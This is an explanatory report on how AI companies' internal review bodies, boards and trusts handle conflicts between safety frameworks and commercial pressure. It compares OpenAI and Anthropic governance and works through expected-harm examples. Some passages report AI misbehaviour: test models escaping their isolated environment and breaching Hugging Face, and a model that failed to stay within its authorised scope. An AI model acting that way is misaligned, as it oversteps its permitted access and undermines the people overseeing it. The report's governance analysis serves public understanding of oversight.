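# How AI companies' internal review bodies handle conflicts between safety commitments and commercial pressure

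## What internal review bodies do and why safety promises clash with commercial goals

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and several have published safety commitments, which state what they will do in response to the results, or what they will not release, to keep risk down. A safety framework sets out a developer's commitments on the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. By June 2026, five of nine leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not.

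A review body is any group inside or attached to a developer that checks each model against the framework, before or after release. Its work informs the release decision, which is the choice to make a model or feature available, delay it, restrict it or cancel it. Some review bodies have only advisory power, meaning they make recommendations and someone else decides. Others have stop power and can block or delay a release even when management wants to go ahead.

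Safety commitments can conflict with commercial goals because AI companies earn money by releasing models. A finished model brings in no customers until it is released, and a rival may win them first.

### Four kinds of review body

Working-level review teams do the testing. Managers hire them like any other staff, and they see more than anyone else, including the model itself, the raw results and odd failures that summaries leave out. They have little formal power because they report to the people who make the decisions, and those people can also reorganise them. In July 2026 OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and passed the work to senior staff in other teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* pointed out that this left no single team with the whole picture.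 OpenAI still slowed its next model in August because of the model's cyber abilities. The company has not said who made that decision, so it is weak evidence about what the team's absence changed.

Executives appoint management committees from senior staff in several departments. The committees mostly work from written reports on the tests and the proposed protections, and their power is usually advisory, as with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Some developers give the job to named executives instead. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's framework, approves the relevant development and release decisions, and the chief executive makes the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more testing, require more protection or approve the model.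 Google DeepMind lists several councils that may review a plan, but the Future of Life Institute could not establish which, if any, can halt a release without the executives. These comparisons rest mainly on published documents, which describe formal powers but contain little about how people use them.

Board committees and trusts sit above management. Directors usually appoint a committee from their own members, while a trust's trustees may choose their own successors. Both see management's decisions and the reports behind them, generally later and in less detail than the people below. If anyone inside a company has the power to stop a release, it tends to be one of these bodies. OpenAI (2025) gives its board's Safety and Security Committee authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in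 the company and elect a growing share of the board, eventually a majority, but they have less control over individual releases. They receive the decision and the risk report, and the Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether they can veto. However, the board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose more risk than it does. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) also gave the trust power to request outside review of risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers.

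Board-level review bodies are uncommon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers and found that only three had oversight by a board-level risk committee. It also found that the chief executive had substantial discretion in most decisions to release or hold models.

Advisory boards of outsiders are the loosest arrangement. The company picks the members and normally decides what they see, and the members can only advise. BSR, a consultancy that helps companies build such boards, recommends in *Five Considerations for Companies Setting up Digital Ethics Advisory Boards* that an internal team bring cases to the board and carry its advice back. Whoever runs that team has a good deal of influence over which problems the board hears about. OpenAI's planned Frontier Risk Council is one such board, which *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High'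 Risk* (Coulton, 2025) described as an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners. Outsiders whom a company ignores can still resign in public. Nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, did so in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

### From test to release

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and hopes to sell it in six weeks. The steps below follow OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes them in unusual detail, though other developers arrange them differently.

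Before any testing, the company sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger required safeguards such as filters, monitoring and security controls. OpenAI uses two levels. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and "Critical" if, for instance, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them while the model is still in development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

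The testing team then runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The team uses a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out after testing ends.

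The results go into a Capabilities Report, which the reviewing committee uses to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is too thin to tell, the committee can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the team writes a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The committee can then recommend release, request more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions.

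Someone then decides whether to accept the residual risk. At OpenAI, this is the chief executive or their designee. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet Californian and European law, also requires the company to record why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

A model can do damage before any customer uses it. Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems before or without public release, has become a separate decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company tightened these controls after two models under test escaped their isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, another AI company, in the summer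 of 2026.

After a model is released, the work becomes monitoring, which involves automated detection of misuse, human investigators, user reports and a plan for incidents. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the published report for its most capable models. One of its grounds for considering an update unnecessary is that it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

### Where commercial pressure enters

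Pressure to meet a launch date affects testing first. If training runs late and the date doesn't move, reviewers have less time. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that shorter development cycles make review more procedural and less substantive. The study compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents and reports. This evidence makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how often it operates.

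Companies sometimes delay a release over safety concerns despite commercial deadlines. OpenAI announced that it was holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model the day before its annual developer conference, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and keeping it from giving up when a task gets hard. The new model was more persistent than its predecessors but fell short on staying within scope. Because customers would have paid for that persistence, a reviewer who objects in a case like this is also objecting to part of the product.

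A rival's release can lead a company to lower its own safety standard. OpenAI reserves the right to reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It may do so only if overall risk does not rise meaningfully, it announces the change, and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. There is a reasonable argument for this, since holding back achieves less once a competitor sells the same capability. But it also means that one careless developer can cause others to weaken their commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

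Large customers push companies to weaken safeguards, often after the committee has finished its review. A customer may ask the company to remove a filter or lift a restriction that the committee may have relied on when it judged the residual risk. These contracts can be large enough to matter to the whole firm. The US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic gave up the contract over the model's use in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

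When a company sells shares, a delay becomes news for investors. The sale can also give reviewers a reason to hope for good news if the company pays them partly in shares. Investors may put pressure on the structure of oversight as well as on decisions about particular models. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business, a change its leadership called necessary to attract more investment. The nonprofit dropped the plan in May 2025 after outside pressure.

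### Why the clash is structural

An AI company writes its own safety promises, judges whether it has kept them, and earns money from releasing its models. These roles conflict even when the people filling them act in good faith.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The document OpenAI wrote to satisfy regulators includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI says it set the higher bar to keep attention on the worst cases, and it handles lesser harms elsewhere. Still, the financial threshold is more than a hundred times higher where OpenAI, rather than regulators, had the final say over what counts.

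A company can also judge its own compliance with a safety policy while rewriting that policy. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses in its first year under its own policy, including a round of tests that finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and its new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, on the ground that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be right, and the company deserves credit for reporting even a three-day delay. But the same organisation set the deadline, missed it, assessed the consequences and moved it. It had published eight versions of the policy by May 2026, four of them that year.

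In a hypothetical case, a company has a model ready, but its reviewers want a delay to strengthen the safeguards. The delay would cost the company $40 million and reduce the chance of a $20 billion harm from 0.5% to 0.2%.

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size:

- Release now: 0.5% × $20 billion = $100 million
- Release after the delay: 0.2% × $20 billion = $40 million

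The delay therefore avoids $60 million of expected harm at a cost of $40 million, so society, including the company, gains $20 million. But suppose the company would bear only a tenth of any harm, through lawsuits and lost business, because it can't lose more than it owns and many victims would never trace their losses to one model. Its share of the avoided harm is then $6 million, so waiting leaves it $34 million worse off.

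With these odds, any delay costing between $6 million and $60 million benefits society but loses the company money. The company would have to bear two thirds of the harm to break even on this delay.

The example leaves out what users lose when a useful model arrives late, which raises the social cost of waiting. The result also depends heavily on how much the delay reduces the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure well. The break-even point is a reduction of 0.2 percentage points. If the delay cut the chance by 0.1 points instead of 0.3, it would avoid only $20 million of harm, and releasing at once would be better for everyone. Honest experts could easily disagree by that much, and when they do, the company has a $40 million incentive to favor the lower estimate.

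A company's legal form can ease this conflict. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both public benefit corporations, which have a stated public purpose alongside profit. This gives their directors more room to accept the $34 million loss, but someone still has to be willing to take it.

People who agree on all of this still differ on four questions. Should executives, a committee or someone outside the company make the final decision? Should whoever decides use their judgement in each case or apply rules written in advance, such as if-then commitments (if a model reaches a given level, the company will first take a given step)? How independent of management do reviewers need to be in their appointment, pay and access to information? What check, if any, should outsiders have on the decision?

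## The case for letting executives decide on a committee's advice

At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the release decision after hearing from specialists. Defenders of this arrangement argue that a release decision involves much more than the specialists' subjects, and that one identifiable person should answer for it. Their argument doesn't depend on executives knowing more about biological weapons than the specialists do.

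### Why one person should decide

Suppose a committee of ten approves a model that later causes serious harm. Each member can truthfully say that nine others agreed, and the chief executive can say that the committee cleared it. If the chief executive has to accept the risk personally, the board knows whom to question and, if necessary, dismiss. The executive is also less tempted to stop thinking about the risk once the committee has signed off.

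An executive also sees more of what is at stake. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) concentrates on severe harm in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates its own development. A release has other consequences, including lesser harms, benefits to users, and the drawbacks of delay. Someone has to weigh all of these against each other, and an expert on pathogens has no special skill at that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company's periodic Risk Reports to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and if so why.

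Many safety measures need money and staff that only management can reassign. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring compulsory whenever it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing required, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the start of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees to safety projects. A committee that could only block releases could not have ordered any of these measures.

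Speed matters most when something goes wrong. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced a pause in internal work with its upcoming Astra model until it met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Under the Preparedness Framework's fast track for sudden risks, the SAG handles a report urgently and its chair coordinates the immediate response with management.

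Reviewers may be more candid when they only advise. If an objection automatically stops a launch, a reviewer has to be very sure before raising one, and colleagues will lobby hard against it. An adviser can write down a doubt that is 30% likely to matter and leave someone else to weigh it. This is plausible, though it assumes that advisers don't suffer in other ways for raising doubts.

Most of these arguments support letting executives stop or slow a release, but they do much less to support the controversial power to release a model against the committee's advice. A safety committee would hardly have objected to OpenAI's monitoring or Anthropic's delay. Amodei has called for regulators who could block releases and internal use, so he does not seem to think that executives should always have the last word. Executives who see the whole company can also misjudge the risk. OpenAI was not running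 its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, by its chief scientist's account, it had underestimated what the model could do.

Anyone who defends overriding a committee has to argue that committees are sometimes too cautious, which may well be true. People will blame a safety committee for a disaster it allowed, but hardly anyone will blame it for a useful model that arrived three months late. The $40 million delay in the earlier example was good for society only if it reduced the risk enough, but a committee that expects blame only for disasters would recommend the delay either way.

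Executives err toward too little caution, because the company bears only part of the harm it causes. An executive guided by the company's finances will overrule a committee that is too cautious, but will also overrule one that is right. The case for letting executives decide therefore requires a penalty for wrongly overruling the committee.

### How OpenAI's procedure works

Under Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, the SAG reviews the Capabilities Report and then the Safeguards Report, as described earlier. When it judges the safeguards, it also considers how much risk other companies' models already create. It then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection, and sends the recommendation and its reasons to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision.

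A model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended networks meets the High threshold in cybersecurity. The SAG might find that users can evade the model's filters too easily, and recommend limiting it to vetted security firms for now. The chief executive can follow that advice, or decide that the filters are good enough and release the model to everyone. The framework forbids releasing a High model without sufficient safeguards, but the chief executive makes management's final decision on what counts as sufficient. A release against the SAG's advice would therefore look like a disagreement about evidence, and would be hard to call a breach of the rules.

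OpenAI openly described this division of power in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2. The framework's finer details give management even more power.

Management appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which management can renew, with the stated aim of combining experience with fresh perspectives. A member who advises against a launch may therefore need the same executives to reappoint them within a year. When the SAG needs a final decision of its own, the chair makes it, so a divided committee can still issue a single recommendation, decided by someone management chose.

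Management can also decide without the SAG taking part. The framework's stated reason is that the SAG should not be able to "filibuster". This is a fair concern, because a committee that never finishes its review can block a launch in practice, whatever its formal role. But a deadline for the SAG's advice would solve the same problem and still ensure that the advice arrived before the decision. OpenAI's exemption is broader and applies even when the matter is not urgent and the SAG is not late.

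When the SAG asks for more work, it should try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks of severe harm". If two safeguards reduce the risk equally, it is sensible to choose the one that disrupts the launch less. The instruction becomes a problem when nobody knows which safeguard would be enough, because it then favours the smaller request. The framework contains no instruction to prefer the more protective option when the evidence is unclear.

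The SAG does settle some matters itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a given ability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. These powers are useful because a model outside the framework gets no review under it. The SAG also reviews proposed changes to the framework, but there too it only recommends.

Constantin reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that its major reinforcement learning runs should continue only with structured safety documentation, and wrote that it was still working on a framework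 to codify this.

In November, OpenAI wrote that it "may" review its determinations with the SAG. The statement covers training and internal deployment as well as public release, so it could mean only that smaller decisions don't go to the committee. It is still looser than version 2, under which the SAG reviews every release the framework covers. Version 2 remains the fullest public account of who decides.

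In version 2, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold, but Astra reached it before the update. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI on 1 September, designated the model Critical in cybersecurity under the existing framework and set out the safeguards such a model needs. An executive with wide discretion is useful when somebody has to act before the rules are ready, but the company is then writing the standard for a product it has already built.

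### Anthropic's two deciders and Google DeepMind's councils

Anthropic's policy, in version 3.4 of July 2026, has no standing committee like the SAG. Its subject experts draft a Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks some trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who decide together whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the development and release plans that depend on it can go ahead. The procedure has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

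The RSO also makes judgement calls where the policy is unclear, receives reports that someone has broken it, and checks major contracts against it. The contract check is valuable when a large customer wants a safeguard removed. This gives one member of staff a lot of responsibility. Anthropic partly addresses that by letting employees report problems to at least one executive outside the RSO's reporting line, and by also sending complaints about the RSO to a board member.

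After the chief executive and the RSO approve a Risk Report, they must promptly send it, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees also receive the full report. A director can therefore compare the executives' decision with their staff's objections without having to ask for either. OpenAI's framework does not provide for such automatic delivery.

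The weak point is timing, because the board and the trust hear only after the executives have decided, except where the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals pose. Risk Reports also come out every three to six months, not with each model. For a release between reports, the policy names the RSO as the approver. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, but the policy does not require internal feedback on that analysis to be delivered in the same way.

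These documents are long. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, devotes more than sixty pages to the danger of misaligned models in high-stakes settings alone, with a section on the limitations of its own argument and a review of the assessment by Claude, the company's model. A chief executive with many other matters to weigh will depend heavily on the specialists' summary, which weakens the claim that the person at the top sees all the trade-offs. However, an awkward finding is hard to remove from a document that hundreds of colleagues can read.

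Google DeepMind's position is harder to describe because the powers of its several councils are unclear from outside. The Future of Life Institute recommends that the company clarify who decides, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. Google DeepMind has more to decide now that its Frontier Safety Framework also covers manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment.

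Someone who favours executive decision should find this more worrying than OpenAI's arrangement. The main advantage of a single decision-maker is that everyone knows whom to hold responsible, and a list of councils doesn't make that clear. The institute's reviewers found xAI weaker still, with no defined decision-maker and no advisory or oversight body. They found no board power over release decisions at Meta.

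The institute's panel of seven experts gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C. The panel used evidence up to 3 June 2026, mainly public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Google DeepMind's staff may already know who makes the final decision, in which case the company could answer this criticism by publishing a short explanation.

### What it costs to ignore the advice

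The main objection to letting executives decide is that they can ignore advice without consequence. Even if the SAG gives clear, correct advice against releasing a model, the chief executive can release it anyway. The Future of Life Institute asks OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the SAG because a review body that management can overrule gives little binding protection.

Defenders can reply, with some justification, that executives face checks when they override the SAG, because OpenAI keeps written reasons and its board can step in. OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the SAG, along with the SAG's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendations, except where the material is highly sensitive. When OpenAI records why it accepts a model's risk, it also draws on those recommendations. The board's Safety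 and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse management's actions.

However, the record is thinnest when management overrides the SAG. The Preparedness Framework does not require the chief executive to explain in writing why they rejected the SAG's advice, or to tell the board committee that they did. The committee has "visibility into processes" and can ask questions, but it has to know there is something to ask about. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it doesn't have to include the SAG's recommendation. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether management has ever overridden the SAG, or how often. An employee who requested the summary might notice a mismatch, and would then have to decide whether to raise it.

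The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much a written record would have to cost the company. If the company bears a tenth of the expected harm, its two options look like this:

- Release now: 10% × $100 million = $10 million
- Wait: $40 million for the delay + 10% × $40 million = $44 million

Suppose that ignoring written advice would raise the company's share of the harm, because courts and customers punish recklessness more severely than bad luck. Releasing at once becomes the more expensive option only if that share exceeds 44%. If the record has an even chance of becoming public, the share must exceed 78% when it does, because the average of 78% and the 10% that applies otherwise is 44%. For a $20 billion disaster, a 78% share is $15.6 billion.

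These numbers are invented, and a chief executive may worry more about disgrace than the company does about having to pay. But they suggest that a record someone might read after a disaster is a weak deterrent. The record has to go early to someone who can act on it.

Lawsuits could make it riskier for executives to reject a committee's advice. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In such a case, a written warning that management had rejected would be very useful to the state. An executive who foresees this has a reason to take written advice seriously, but also a reason to prefer that advisers raise their doubts in conversation.

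Even a full count of overrides would be hard to interpret. If management had never rejected the SAG's advice, it might be because management always listens, or because the SAG recommends only what management will accept. Annual reappointment and the instruction to avoid disruption both make the second explanation more likely.

Management also controls the teams that produce the SAG's evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke up its catastrophic-risk team in July, which may be an example, but OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains in place (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

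This is also why the institute's proposal to make the SAG's findings binding would achieve less than it seems to if OpenAI changed nothing else. Management would still choose the members, the chair and the length of their terms, so within a year it could have a committee more to its liking. For binding findings to constrain management, the committee would also need members whom management can't easily replace.

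As a smaller reform, OpenAI could leave the decision with the chief executive but require them to give the Safety and Security Committee written reasons before any release that goes against the SAG's advice. The company would still have one accountable decision-maker, who could stop a model immediately without asking anyone. The rule would add very little work in the ordinary case where management and the SAG agree, and some delay when they disagree. However, a board committee that wanted the launch as much as management did might let it go ahead without challenge.

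The notice would have to come before the release to be worth much. The board can already order OpenAI to withdraw a model, but it can't undo an attack that someone carried out with the model in the meantime.

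## The case for an independent committee that can stop a release

Supporters of an independent committee argue that the people responsible for revenue should not make the final decision on safety. Warning a board committee about a risky release achieves little if the committee can't stop the release or wants it for the same reasons as management.

Supporters of an independent committee need not think badly of executives. Investors and directors judge a chief executive partly on revenue, and the next set of results will include the cost of a delay but not any disaster it prevented. A chief executive will therefore tend to read doubtful evidence in favour of release, and evidence about dangerous abilities is usually doubtful. In the earlier example, honest experts could disagree about whether the delay was justified, so whoever settles that disagreement decides whether the release goes ahead.

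Medical research already separates running a trial from approving it. A scientist who wants to run a trial on people needs approval from an institutional review board, even if the scientist is honest and the trial is promising.

The power to stop a release also changes how management prepares for the decision. Executives who need the committee's consent have to prepare safeguards good enough to obtain it, whereas if they only had to hear its advice, they could prepare a defence of what they already meant to do. Needing consent can even help a chief executive, who can tell an impatient customer that someone else makes the decision.

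A committee with this power preserves the accountable decision-maker whom defenders of executive control want, because management still proposes each release and answers for it. Management just needs the committee's approval as well. Suppose management wrongly clears 20% of unsafe models, and a committee would make the same mistake just as often. If their errors are unrelated, only 4% of unsafe models get past both (20% × 20%). Needless delays also become more common. If each wrongly holds back 10% of safe models, together they hold back 19%.

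The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the committee's errors being unrelated to management's. Independent members are of limited use if they see only what management shows them, because they will mostly repeat management's mistakes and the share of unsafe models that get through will stay near 20%.

### How to design the committee

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, is the most detailed guide to setting up such a body. It defines an ethics board broadly, as a group meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, so its options range from an advisory panel to a body that can veto a release. It covers five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether those decisions bind the company, and its resources.

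A review board's responsibilities can include advising directors, overseeing releases, helping to assess risks, checking the company's risk management, interpreting its principles and receiving reports from whistleblowers. Advice on research priorities or partnerships can influence a company long before a launch, but directors can ignore it. Oversight of releases comes later and has a more direct effect. Helping with risk assessments provides a second check, though Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may become less thorough if they count on the board to catch mistakes. A board with the power to stop releases could do all of this, but part-time members would then have less time for each release.

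Legal structure largely determines who can remove the board. An external board is a separate legal entity, usually tied to the company by a contract. Management can't easily punish its members, and the board could serve several developers and build expertise. But it learns about the company slowly, and few companies want to give an outside body real power over them. An internal board consists of employees, who hear about problems early and know whom to ask, but senior management can dismiss them or close the board. Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, is an external board that is unusually separate from the company. Meta funds a trust whose trustees appoint the board's members, but Meta appoints the trustees.

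Committee members need enough technical knowledge to question a test result and enough standing for executives to listen. If the company appoints each new member, it can gradually change the committee's direction. If members choose their own successors, no one outside the committee has that influence, and poorly chosen first members may choose poor successors. Removal should require a special majority and a serious reason such as misconduct, because a company that can remove members over decisions it dislikes effectively controls those decisions.

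Google dissolved its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019, about a week after announcing it, because of objections to its membership. The members included Kay Coles James, the president of a right-wing think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company. Employees petitioned to have members removed, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, publicly resigned. A separate selection committee with time to consult staff might have foreseen the reaction, though no list would have pleased everyone. Because the council was only advisory, its collapse is evidence about the legitimacy of such bodies but offers little evidence about giving them the power to stop a release.

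Voting rules can decide whether a model is released. Suppose a committee has four members and needs three votes to act. Two members with doubts can hold up a release if it requires the committee's approval, but not if it goes ahead unless the committee objects. Under the second rule, the release also goes ahead if the committee fails to meet.

The committee's power to stop a release is easier to enforce if it comes from company law, through the company's charter or a special class of shares, than if it comes from a contract. A company that breaks a contract will usually have to pay compensation, but a court may not force it to do what it promised. A committee without enforceable rights can still publish its objections.

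A board's resources include money, time, information and outside expertise. Funding the board directly gives the company leverage over it, but the company can reduce that leverage by paying several years' money into a trust in advance, as Meta did. A member who works two hours a week has about 100 hours a year, compared with roughly 2,000 for a full-time member, but qualified people rarely want to give up their other work. Part-time directors also depend on management for information. Schuett and colleagues think these directors need an independent ally inside the company, which could be the internal audit department or the ethics board.

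### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) initially made recommendations. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) announced that the committee would become an independent board committee and share the full board's power to delay releases. Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Quora's chief executive; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee that year.

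At that stage OpenAI had given the committee its powers and could presumably have taken them back. This became harder in October 2025, when the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, recorded in two restructuring agreements. Several concern the SSC:

- On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
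- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require measures to reduce risk, up to halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but may observe the corporation's board meetings.
- The corporation must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- Within a year, at least one more director must sit on the nonprofit's board alone.

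The mission-only rule addresses the conflict in the earlier example. The delay benefited society but lost the company money, so a director who looked at the company's finances would have opposed it. A director who may consider only the mission must ignore the company's lost revenue, but can still count what users lose by waiting, since a useful model benefits humanity too. The rule can also lead directors to support a delay that they should oppose. If the delay avoids only $20 million of harm, it leaves society as a whole worse off, but the directors can't count the company's $40 million loss against it.

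The rule's effect depends largely on which decisions it covers. OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of "safety and security", so an executive could treat a military contract or a testing schedule as ordinary business and still take money into account. The wording of the committee's approval right isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell whether the SSC must consent to each release or must step in to stop one. That difference decided the outcome for the committee of four.

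The SSC's approval right is contractual, which might make it hard to enforce if the corporation refused to comply. But the nonprofit holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The agreements also provide for regular meetings between OpenAI's leaders and the attorney general's office, which can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. An outside authority can therefore ask whether the committee is doing its job, and few internal review bodies have comparable backing.

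When the agreements were new, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, said in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that the commitments could matter a great deal or turn out to be "words on paper". In September 2026, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology published a point-by-point assessment, Not For Private Gain (2026). The groups judged OpenAI compliant on the power to halt releases because Kolter had testified in court that the committee had formally requested delays. They rated it "potentially noncompliant" on the mission-only rule and on resources for the nonprofit. Both groups regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, and some of their lower ratings reflect a lack of public information. OpenAI could address several of those ratings by publishing documents it already has.

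OpenAI announced Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026, after the two groups completed their assessment. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has power over who sits on the company's board, which gives it only indirect power over releases. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, as described in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and the board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so unlike the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, they don't need management to reappoint them.

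The trust holds one share of a special class, Class T. The share pays nothing and the trustees can't sell it, but it lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. This power over directors is the more enforceable kind of right because it comes from company law. Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

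To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them. Those directors would then have to win a vote and instruct management. This could easily take longer than a launch allows. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found in the documents for Anthropic's share sale. Anthropic also expects the trust to focus on long-range issues and stay out of day-to-day decisions.

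The trust's role in reviewing particular risks comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 3.2, the April 2026 update, Anthropic gave the trust a say over outside reviews and formally required regular briefings for the trustees. These powers help the trustees learn about a problem early, but they are less secure than the Class T share because Anthropic revises the policy every few months.

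The trust's control of the board is also weaker than it first appears. In October 2026, shortly before the share sale, the pseudonymous writer loops worked out who had elected each director (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). The trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats, but one had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive normally breaks ties, so he would have had the deciding vote if the board had split along those lines while the trustees left the seat empty.

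The share-sale documents changed the arrangement again. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors by itself and other shareholders elect three more. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent. The founders are likely to control that committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei will be on it.

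If the trust's three directors wanted to delay a model by two months and the three shareholder-elected directors wanted to release it, the seventh director would decide. That director needed the founders' approval to get the job, and the trustees would also need the committee's consent to remove that director. In The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how Anthropic is governed.

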